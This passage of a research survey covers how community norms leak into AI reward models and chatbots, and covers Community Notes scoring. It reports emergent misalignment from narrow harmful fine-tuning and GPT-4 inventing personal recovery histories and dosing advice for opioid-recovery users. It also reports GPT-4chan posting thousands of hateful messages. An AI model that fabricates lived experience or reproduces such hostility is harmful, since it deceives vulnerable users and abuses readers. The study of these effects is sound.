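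The paper's experiments suggest that the fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already play. Fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on a pattern of internal activity that the model already had. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

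Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier would often prevent it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across many models, but also cites evidence that the measured rate depends substantially on the judge and threshold. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies considerably from question to question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether such generalisation is surprising given the original model.

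This research has only limited bearing on conversational norms because its training data were harmful and narrow, while pooled feedback covers many subjects and is mostly harmless. Still, the security-course result suggests that a model fine-tuned on the insults in r/RoastMe without the requests for them might learn to be cruel, while one that sees the requests might learn to play along with a game. A developer could test this by training one model on the replies alone and another on the replies with the subreddit's rules, then comparing how they treat people who did not ask for insults.

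### General standards that override local ones

Leakage can also happen in reverse, when a model applies a general standard where a community has its own. *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, the study of opioid-recovery subreddits, had GPT-4 answer 17,341 requests for support and used a second language model to judge whether the answers followed the communities' norms. About 35% gave prescriptive guidance, such as specific doses, which both the written rules and the members' votes discourage. About 40% did not match the kind of support the person wanted. When someone vented about their clinic, for example, GPT-4 offered a sentence of sympathy followed by a plan for appealing the clinic's decision.

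Ordinary feedback data could produce this behaviour. Movva and colleagues found that Anthropic's raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, and that Community Alignment's raters preferred practical steps to advice about one's state of mind. On Reddit, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance did better. GPT-4 may have learned a standard of helpfulness that suits most requests and applied it to people who mainly wanted someone to listen. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's feedback data. Newer models may do better than this 2023 version.

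More conformity would not always have been an improvement, because some local norms assume that the speaker is a person and a member of the community, and a model cannot honestly follow them. Members value replies from people who have been through recovery themselves, and in 30% of its answers GPT-4 met this norm by inventing a personal history. In one answer, it claimed to have gone through quitting Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. In another, it said it had started on a dose of 2 mg and found it too high, and it recommended a lower one. GPT-4 also used "addicts" and "clean", words that members use among themselves but that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse considers stigmatising.

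Who is speaking matters even more for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Annotators from the group in question said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, once supposing that the author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with the score from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting abusive text. This table gives the average gap, where 0 would be a perfect match:

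| Slur | Author supposed to be in the group | Author supposed to be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word fit the annotators' views about outsiders using the word far better than their views about members using it. Every such post scored at least 0.40. A post about smoking twenty "fags" at once, British slang for cigarettes, also scored high. Perspective receives only a post's text, not its author's identity, so a community that relied on it would lose some of its own members' conversation.

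However, there may be no single local norm for a better tool to apply. Agreement among the annotators was very low for all three slurs. On whether to report a post, it never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 21 people took part, recruited through organisations for AI researchers, so the averages are rough. Perspective is a classifier, not a chatbot, so the results do not show how a chatbot would respond to a user who writes this way.

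Training can also reduce variety in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), human-written stories from the *New Yorker* differed clearly in style from stories in two collections of more ordinary fiction. After reinforcement learning, models' continuations of the three kinds of story were similar in style. The effect was strongest for the *New Yorker* stories and varied between model families.

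### How to measure leakage

The simplest test for leakage is to remove or swap the cue that identifies a community. A researcher asks the model the same question under a science forum's name, under a film forum's name and with no name, then counts how many replies cite sources. The question itself must not hint at where it came from. If the rate is equally high in all three cases, the name isn't affecting how often the model cites sources. That is leakage only if citations are unwelcome in some of those settings, which the researcher has to learn from the people there.

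OpenAI ran a test of this kind repeatedly during training, comparing replies with and without the Nerdy prompt. Repeating the test helps distinguish a habit that grew with the reward from one the model already had. *ComPO*'s random-name test instead swapped the cue, which measured whether the model's replies were sensitive to the community.

Removing a cue can reveal a habit but not which community it came from. For that, a developer can retrain without one community and compare the results. Here is a calculation with invented numbers. A developer trains one policy on feedback from all the forums, a second without the science forum's pairs, and a third without an equal number of pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. Each policy answers 1,000 questions in each setting, and the table gives the share of answers that cite sources:

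| Setting | All forums | Without the science forum | Without random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science forum | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Film forum | 24% | 15% | 22% |
| Support forum | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| General questions | 30% | 21% | 27% |

Comparing the first two policies suggests that the science forum raised the rate outside its own setting by 9, 10 and 9 percentage points, or 9.3 on average. But the second policy also had less training data. The third policy had equally little, so the effect of the science forum is the last column minus the middle one:

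- science forum: 68 − 48 = 20 points
- film forum: 22 − 15 = 7 points
- support forum: 16 − 8 = 8 points
- general questions: 27 − 21 = 6 points

The science forum's feedback raised citations by 20 points in that forum and by an average of 7 points elsewhere, a ratio of 0.35. If members of the film forum welcome the extra citations and members of the support forum do not, the 7-point increase in the film forum is useful learning and the 8-point increase in the support forum is leakage.

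With 1,000 answers per setting, the random choice of questions would rarely shift these differences by more than about 4 points. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different policies, so the developer should train each version several times. Removing one forum will understate the effect of a norm that similar forums share. If a history forum also rewards citations, the policy can still learn the habit there, so it would be better to remove both forums. The norm may also survive in any training text written by an earlier model, as the goblins did.

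Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of compute. Developers can use less by reversing or removing the labels that reflect one preference and retraining only the reward model, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals. This works only for preferences they have already identified.

A researcher can also test a finished reward model by varying one quality while holding the content fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a reply to add jargon, then remove the jargon in a second rewrite. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any awkwardness from rewriting would affect both. To measure leakage, a researcher could create such pairs for questions from several communities and ask members of each which version they prefer. If the reward model adds the same bonus for jargon everywhere but only the engineers like it, the engineers' preference has leaked into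 the scores for other communities.

Changing only one quality of a reply is hard. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that making replies friendlier often made them seem less professional. The friendlier version added exclamation marks in 67% of the pairs where it seemed less professional and in 29% of the others. A drop in reward for a friendly reply might therefore come from the punctuation.

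Correcting a preference everywhere can cause new problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened reward models' general preference for long replies. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer reply. The paper also argues that suppressing one bias can push a model towards others, and that sycophancy and a confident tone are most likely to replace length.

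## Training one model that keeps communities distinct

A model can keep a science forum's norms out of a support forum only if its behaviour can vary between the two. The simplest way to allow this is to put the subreddit's name in the prompt, which improved the replies in *ComPO*. But the benefit may be uneven. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had Gemini models comment on news stories about COVID-19, then compared the tone with that of popular comments from the subreddit where each story had appeared. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the subreddit's name improved the match in 95 of 207 subreddits and worsened it in 75. The name clearly did not help everywhere, although with only about eleven stories per subreddit, chance alone would change many of these scores.

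Other methods build the differences between communities into training.

### How PrefPalette weighs 19 qualities

*PrefPalette* is a reward model that scores a reply partly through 19 qualities. Nine concern style: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are basic human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

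Like the *ValueScope* team, the researchers used rewritten comments to isolate each quality. They had a large language model rewrite 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits at five levels of a given quality, producing 340,000 rewrites per quality. They then trained a small predictor for each quality on pairs of rewrites of the same comment, in which one had more of the quality than the other. The 19 predictors ordered unseen pairs correctly at least 98% of the time.

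Those unseen pairs came from the same rewriting process, so the predictors may do worse on ordinary comments. The rewrites also change more than the intended trait. In the paper's example for supportiveness, length changes too, from 18 words in the neutral version to 57 in the least supportive and 49 in the most supportive.

The next step combines the predictors with a main model that reads the post and the reply. The main model represents them as a list of numbers, h, and each predictor supplies a list of its own, h_i. A small network compares the two and gives quality i a relevance u_i. The model then calculates

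α_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

combined representation = h + γ Σ_i α_i h_i

where α_i is the attention weight of quality i and γ sets how much the qualities count overall. The weights add up to 1. If sarcasm had a relevance of 2, humour 1 and the other 17 qualities 0, sarcasm would get 27% of the weight, humour 10% and each of the others about 4%. The model computes the reply's score from the combined representation, and it learns from pairs of comments with different vote totals.

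The formula computes the weights from the post and the reply, without taking the community's name as an input. A community's profile is the average of these weights over its comments.

During training, the researchers switched the predictors off more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the main model would learn what they contributed. The finished model can run without them, which takes less compute, but then it produces no weights to inspect.

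### Accuracy against the alternatives

The researchers trained on comments from 2022 and tested on other comments from 45 subreddits. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, 2022 | Accuracy, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 56.3% | not reported |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 57.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | not reported |
| Dialog-RPT | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope | 83.7% | 68.0% |
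| PrefPalette-Score | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Dialog-RPT is an ordinary reward model trained on the votes, and the ValueScope model adds information about timing. PrefPalette-Score adds the predictors' scores to the text of the reply instead of using attention.

The paper's main result is that PrefPalette is 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o, a lead of 27 percentage points. But GPT-4o was not trained on these votes, and the ordinary reward model already beats it by 23 points. Timing information adds roughly another 2.8 points, which leaves 1.2 for the 19 qualities. A version of PrefPalette without the qualities scored 83.7%, which supports this estimate. The qualities added 4.1 points in r/humor but only 0.9 in r/Conservative.

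Accuracy fell by 15.6 points on comments from January 2023, about as much as the ValueScope model's did. Norms in 45 communities are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. The models may have learned a lot about the topics and running jokes of 2022. If so, developers would have to retrain them often.

### Scholarly, combative and supportive communities

In r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation had the largest weights, and directness mattered less than in any other community. Sarcasm and directness ranked highest in r/RoastMe and in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad orders literally. Supportiveness had the most influence in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum for people with abusive parents.

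These profiles are plausible, but a weight measures how much a quality matters to the prediction, not whether the community likes it. Weights can't be negative, so sarcasm could have a large weight even in a community that punishes it. Some results are also strange. For example, tradition was one of the two most important qualities in r/2meirl4meirl, a community for bleak jokes about one's own life.

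The researchers checked the weights for r/AskHistorians against human ratings. Stimulation had a correlation of 0.10 with votes, while security and power, which had low weights, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. The signs fit the weights, but each figure is based on 100 pairs of comments, so 0.10 is about one standard error from zero. Length in characters had a correlation of 0.12. The weights are best used to suggest what to investigate in a community.

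### Separate models and a router

A developer can also train several specialised models and combine their outputs. To save computing power, each can be an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. *MoMoE*, the moderation system by Goyal and colleagues, uses seven adapters as community "experts", each trained on about 8,000 comments from one subreddit.

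When a comment arrives, a router weights each expert by how closely the comment resembles those in the expert's subreddit. Each selected expert then decides whether to remove the comment. The system either follows the majority or removes the comment if the weights of the experts that chose removal add up to more than 0.5. GPT-4o turns the record of these decisions into a short note for the moderator, with the name of the most heavily weighted expert and a warning if the experts disagreed.

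The system never receives the subreddit's name, so it handles familiar and unfamiliar communities the same way. In the seven familiar subreddits, the better set of experts averaged about 2.4 F1 points lower than the right expert would have alone. In 30 unfamiliar subreddits, the best version scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the best single model trained on the pooled comments.

The router probably contributes little to this. Results generally improved as more experts were included, and majority voting worked best. When all seven experts vote equally, the router's weights have no effect. When the weights were used, a router trained to identify the subreddit left about 73% of decisions to a single expert, and the average score was 0.62. A router that spread the weight more evenly averaged 0.67. The system seems to handle unfamiliar communities mainly by estimating what the familiar ones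 agree on.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) applies a similar idea to written answers. Its default version has six small models, each adapted to left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news or social media. Each one generates a comment on the user's question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, select the one that best fits a value or group the user has named, or compute answer probabilities from each comment and average them. The average can be weighted, for example by each party's share of registered voters.

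One test was to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. ChatGPT's accuracy was 60.0% on its own and 73.0% when it could choose among the comments. Accuracy fell to 45.5% when a router instead chose a single community model for each question in advance, so choosing after reading the comments evidently worked much better.

A developer can cover a missing community by training one more small model. Adding one trained on texts about Asian cultures brought answers 5.2% closer to survey responses from Japan and India, and adding one for African cultures brought them 6.7% closer to responses from Nigeria and Kenya. However, the larger model's final answer reflected only 51% of the community models' comments on average, and a third of its sentences contained nothing from them.

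### Data, small communities and explanations

Many communities have neither clear vote records nor the money to hire raters. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a method that needs only the replies a community has accepted. A language model converts each reply into a point in space, so that similar replies lie close together. A new reply scores well if it lies near many replies that the community accepted in similar conversations. The method uses these scores to label preference pairs, then tunes a model on them in the usual way.

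In seven subreddits with known votes, the method picked the more popular of two replies 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on votes. The reference pool for this test contained both popular and unpopular replies, so the method learned what people typically write (a descriptive norm), which was still a fair guide to what they approve of.

The methods have different requirements:

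| Method | Data needed from each community | Small or new communities | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | None | The name may mean little to the model | Only the prompt |
| PrefPalette | Thousands of vote pairs | Untested, since all its subreddits were very active | Weights on 19 qualities |
| MoMoE | About 8,000 labelled comments per expert | Uses experts from other communities | Each expert's decision |
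| Modular Pluralism | Text without labels | Needs another small model | Each community model's comment |
| Gerard and Volkova | Accepted replies without labels | Unreliable where similar replies are scarce | Similar accepted replies |

None of these approaches has a good solution for small communities. Relying on other communities is easiest but works only when their norms are similar, and *MoMoE* did poorly in r/hillaryclinton. Gerard and Volkova say that small, divided or fast-changing communities still need people to supervise the training. Kumar and colleagues leave open how a model should handle a community with no feedback at all.

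*MoMoE*'s explanations also have limits. The researchers checked 120 of them, and all matched the system's record. A moderator can therefore learn which expert favoured removal, but not whether there was good reason for it.

### When nobody names the community

Most users of a general assistant do not say which community's norms they want it to follow, and often there is no such community. A developer can prepare a model for this by leaving the community's name out of some training examples. Training on those examples is still pooled training, though, and has all the averaging problems described earlier.

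A router can cause norm leakage in a system meant to prevent it if a slight resemblance to one community determines the whole answer. Under *MoMoE*'s weighted rule, any expert with more than half the weight decides alone. Suppose a chatbot used the same rule and a bereaved person asked it how long grief lasts. If a small difference in vocabulary led the router to give a science forum's model a weight of 0.55 and a support forum's model 0.45, the person would get an answer suited to the science forum.

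The three modes of *Modular Pluralism* are possible defaults, but each has a drawback. Summarising every community's view works for political opinions, because one answer can include several. It doesn't work for tone, because a reply cannot be both a joke and a condolence. Choosing one community requires the user to name a value or group. Averaging by population produces a reasonable spread of answers over many conversations, but each person sees only one answer, and somebody must decide which population to use. A model that can follow a thousand communities therefore still needs a default, and the methods in this section do not determine what it should be.

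### Faithful models of hostile communities

The better a model adapts to a community, the better it reproduces that community's hostility. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher demonstrated this in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model tuned on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The board's users often express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, and the model learned to write the same way. According to the OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022), the model generated around 15,000 toxic and racist posts in 24 hours.

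Gerard and Volkova accept that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation by design, and say that any correction has to come from outside the community's signal. One option is to filter the data or the model's output, as *PrefPalette* also suggests. Filtering would catch much of what GPT-4chan wrote, but harmful norms don't always sound hostile. If members of a dieting forum praise one another for eating dangerously little, a model could learn to give the same praise, and a filter for abuse would miss it because the wording is warm and polite.

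Developers could also refuse to model some communities. *Modular Pluralism* asks them to ensure that no community model is specially engineered for malicious purposes. This is too weak because a model trained in good faith on a hateful forum would meet the condition and still produce hate speech. A stricter condition would apply to what the model does, regardless of its developer's intent.

Another reply is that a faithful model can be useful even if nobody should ask it for advice. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) tuned models on communities concerned with dieting and body image, then gave the models a questionnaire used to detect eating disorders. The answers revealed unhealthy beliefs and distinguished communities with different levels of risk. Removing those beliefs from the models would have made the test pointless.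 This is a good argument for building such models for research, but not for letting them reply to a forum's members.

A model of a hostile community may also not represent the community as a whole. Silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to the record, as Gerard and Volkova point out, and organised voting can distort it. If abuse drives away the members who object to it, the remaining feedback will make the abuse look more widely accepted than it was.

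A hostile community's votes can affect a pooled model too, but separate components make that influence easier to remove. A developer who finds that one community's adapter encourages abuse can delete it without changing the others, whereas removing the same votes from a pooled model requires retraining. But deleting the adapter does not remove anything the underlying model had already learned from that forum.

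## Scoring replies by agreement across divided groups

A general model needs a default for conversations in which nobody names a community. One option is to favour replies approved by people who usually disagree, in an attempt to measure the shared part of approval directly. The best-tested example is Community Notes, a feature of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same requirement for notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

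### How Community Notes scores a note

The feature began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. The algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out in *Birdwatch*, treats the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's position f_u and the note's position f_n lie on a scale that the algorithm learns from the ratings. If both positions are on the same side of zero, the predicted rating goes up, and if they are on opposite sides, it goes down. Nobody tells the algorithm what the scale means. On X it closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. The note term, i_n, is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and position,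 and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm chooses all these values together to minimise

squared errors + 0.15 × (squares of μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (squares of f_u and f_n)

The heavier penalty on the first group makes the algorithm explain approval by position where it can. In the 2022 version, the whole procedure had four steps:

1. Leave out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
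2. Fit the formula and give each note a provisional label.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes.
4. Fit the formula again and label the notes.

According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must currently have a note term of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X refits the model every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks.

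In an invented example, 100 people rate two notes. Eighty raters have position +1 and twenty have −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for every rater.

| | Average rating, larger side | Average rating, smaller side | Overall average | Note term | Note position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Note A has the higher average but fails both tests, while Note B passes. Without the penalties, Note A's note term and position are easy to calculate by hand. The larger side rates it 0.8 above the baseline of 0.2, so the note term plus the position equals 0.8. The smaller side rates it 0.2 below the baseline, so the note term minus the position equals −0.2. The note term is therefore 0.3 and the position 0.5, however many raters each side has. By contrast, a pooled reward model ranks by average win rate, so the larger side would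 decide the ranking.

The penalties lower these values slightly when a note has 100 ratings but much more when it has few. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as adding about nine ratings exactly at the baseline to every note. With only ten ratings and the same averages, Note B would have a note term of 0.24 and stay hidden. When only one side has voted, the penalties also determine how much of a note's support the model attributes to the note term and how much to its position. If Note A's first 20 ratings all came from the larger side, its note term would be 0.12 and its position 0.62, a ratio of one to five, because the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy.

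Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared this method with a simpler rule that chose notes with at least 84% helpful ratings. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the simpler rule. Democrats found the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the simpler rule's, and Republicans about ten points more, which narrowed the gap between them. The team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to inflate the winner's results. In a later survey, with a somewhat lower bar for including notes, the reduction in agreement was 26%. A gap remained in that survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

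### Training models to write notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom run Community Notes, proposed using its ratings to train language models. Their paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, and the system would use the note term calculated from those predictions as the reward. People would still provide all the actual ratings and so decide which notes X shows. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, but citations measure how well a paper did overall, not whether opposing groups agreed about it.

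Two substantial field results have appeared since. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer built from existing models that were given instructions but not trained on the ratings. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones.

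The likely reason is that AI notes usually arrived later and so received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because a carefully sourced, neutrally worded note had "corrected" a joke or a piece of satire.

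The second result comes from X's own team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that includes a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of ratings. For 42% of the posts that displayed a note, no human had proposed one.

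This shows that an automated writer can meet the standard at scale, but it does not show how much the training contributed. The system also predicts which posts will attract a successful note, selects among several drafts, rejects weak ones and deletes notes that start badly. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited. They describe the training only as using what people had found helpful, so it may differ from the reward that Li and colleagues proposed.

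### Serving the least satisfied group

Another way to protect smaller groups is to judge a policy by the group that likes it least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups with similar preferences and train a reward model for each. They then look for the policy that achieves

max over policies of min over groups u of [average score from group u − β × (distance from the original model)]

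An experiment on film reviews demonstrated the problem with single reward models that the max-min objective is meant to solve. Most of the raters cared about positive sentiment, and a minority cared about brevity. A model tuned on one reward for everybody wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. The max-min objective prevents this because it maximizes the reward of the least satisfied group, regardless of that group's size. It would suit cases like the imagined college chatbot that left out the Pell Grant, where a minority had an important interest that the majority barely noticed.

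But the objective gives the same protection to a group that is tiny or hostile. Suppose that 1% of people belong to a forum that enjoys seeing others insulted:

| | Score from the 99% | Score from the hostile 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced answer | +6 | −6 |
| Noncommittal answer | +1 | −2 |
| Insult | −6 | +6 |

Max-min averages each group's scores across the policy's replies before taking the minimum. Ignoring the distance penalty, the best policy therefore gives the sourced answer half the time and the insult the other half. Each group's average is then 0, and no other mixture has a higher minimum. If the policy had to give everyone the same reply, max-min would choose the noncommittal answer, whose lowest score is −2. *MPO* (2025) relates max-min to a weighted sum of the groups' scores, with the weights set as unfavourably as possible. Here the weights are one half each, so 1% of people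 count as much as the other 99%.

Using a reply's lowest score across groups also requires comparing scores between groups. Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores within each group, so adding an arbitrary constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as the least satisfied. A developer would have to choose a common scale and decide which groups deserve protection, since the formula doesn't determine either choice.

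A tiny group has less influence on Community Notes because its scale reflects the division that best explains the ratings as a whole. A forum with 1% of the raters will rarely create that division. For the same reason, the method can miss a small group's legitimate complaint.

### Objections to scoring by agreement

The most visible problem with Community Notes is how little it publishes. X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Some notes go unpublished because they have too few ratings, not because people disagree about them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every main check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would pass with more ratings of the same quality, but many notes stop attracting ratings within a day. A supportive rating from someone on the note's own side can also lower its score, because it may raise the algorithm's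 estimate of how partisan the note is.

Simulations also suggest that sparse ratings are a large part of the problem. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on invented notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished, even though all the raters were honest. A reward model that predicts ratings would have less of this problem because developers can use it to simulate as many raters as they want, but its predictions could still be wrong.

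Raters can also act strategically. In the same simulations, a minority of between 5% and 20% could keep helpful notes from appearing. Something similar may already have happened on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and that the note lost its public status after about a day. The timing does not prove that the request caused this, but the journalists found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. If the ratings also train a model, a successful campaign could affect future notes.

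Li and colleagues worry that a model trained to maximise agreement would write in a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. Blandness does little harm in a fact-checking note, which people read for information, but it would ruin most jokes and much advice. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. People on both sides can share a mistaken belief, or trust a confident note without checking its sources, and training a model on their ratings would reward it for being persuasive.

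Using a single scale may be the most serious limitation for conversational norms. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept the simpler model. That was reasonable for a small American pilot dominated by political disputes. But a note that both left and right rate highly could still contain an error that only doctors would notice. If doctors are a small share of the raters, a left–right scale cannot represent their objection, and the note may score well. Conversational norms vary in humour, evidence, formality and personal disclosure, and one scale is unlikely to capture all of these.

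### If the raters were communities

The same formula could apply to whole communities. Each community would have a generosity term and a position, and each reply would have a position and a term for the approval that positions do not explain. The learned scale might then run from serious to playful instead of from left to right.

One advantage over averaging is that having many communities of one kind would affect the result less. In the earlier example of a pooled model, a science forum, a film forum and a meme forum scored a sourced answer +6, +3 and 0, and a joke −5, +2 and +6. Now suppose there are five identical meme forums instead of one. For simplicity, the forums' positions are fixed at +1 for science, 0 for film and −1 for memes, with no penalties or generosity terms.

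| | Average, one forum of each kind | Average, five meme forums | Agreement score, five meme forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced answer | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Joke | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Adding the extra forums gives the joke the highest average score, but the sourced answer still has the higher agreement score, because the method attributes most of the joke's popularity to the meme forums' position on the scale. Agreement scoring would also partly protect against people who create dozens of subreddits to gain influence. It wouldn't protect fully, because the extra forums would help determine the scale when the method is fitted to real data.

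The main obstacle is getting ratings of the same reply from different communities. Community Notes works because people with different viewpoints rate the same note, but a Reddit comment normally gets votes in only one subreddit. A developer could have members of many communities judge the same replies, or use a model of each community to predict its judgement. Prediction takes less work, but it shares a weakness with the study that derived the macro norms, which used agreement among classifiers as a proxy for agreement among moderators.

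Treating a community as one rater also hides disagreement inside it, such as objections from members who have suffered abuse there. Keeping individual members as the raters and recording each member's community would be safer, so that a reply needs support both within and across communities.

When partisans disagree about a fact-checking note, Community Notes treats the part explained by their politics as bias to be removed. But communities often disagree for reasons other than bias. A science forum and a meme forum that disagree about a joke may both be right about what suits their own members, so a developer should keep the position terms. If a user names a community, the model can add that community's position term to the reply's score. Otherwise, it can use the agreement score alone.

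## Which behaviours a general model should adopt

A developer who knows which norms are shared and can build a model that follows local ones still has to decide how the model should behave with people who don't name a community. One key question is how much weight to give to what communities have in common.

### Three positions on the default

The most cautious position is that a general model should adopt only the norms that nearly all communities share. Such a model would cause little norm leakage, because its norms would hold almost everywhere. But the best-established shared norms are prohibitions. They rule out slurs and personal attacks, but don't settle how long an answer should be, whether it should cite a source or whether it should include a joke. The shared rewards don't help much with these choices. A model could learn from them to be funny, for example, but the moderators of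 r/science would object to its jokes.

A second position is that the model should also follow local norms whenever it knows the setting, so that it can joke in a meme forum and cite sources in a history forum. This fits the evidence that communities want different things. However, some local norms are harmful, such as praising people for eating dangerously little, and others make sense only for human members. The model also needs a default for when it doesn't know the setting.

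Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a single standard in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, that run on the same language model. Either app could do either job, but someone who opens the comedy app has accepted the norms of comedy and can't reasonably complain about a joke. Using one standard for both would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that fails to please any audience because it tries to please them all.

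The sequel by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, explains why general assistants tend to be bland. Designers who cannot tell whether a user is in a quiet library or a noisy casino have to choose a default that suits the less forgiving place. The researchers would prefer many specialised systems that have more information about their surroundings, that communities can customise, and that keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share the decisions.

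Leibo and colleagues doubt whether anyone could identify a universal core of norms. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people cannot easily tell which of their own norms other cultures share, because breaking a local norm feels as wrong as breaking a shared one. This is a good reason not to ask people, including a developer's staff, which norms are universal. It is a weaker objection to comparing what many communities remove, because that comparison does not depend on anyone's sense of what is universal.

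The case against a single standard is also much stronger for tone than for prohibitions. Hardly anyone in the library or the casino wants a model to insult them. Leibo and colleagues themselves would let communities customise their systems only within "broader societal constraints", and they accept that diverse societies often rely on widely held condemnations of extreme acts. They regard these condemnations as products of history that people can revise, but in practice the condemnations would work much like a shared core of prohibitions.

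The example of the two apps also works only because the user has picked one. A general assistant may get a request for a joke and a question about a bereavement in the same conversation. The second and third positions therefore differ mainly over what to do when the setting is unknown. Under one, the model falls back on the core, while under the other, developers would design products so that the setting is seldom unknown.

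### What the conversation is for

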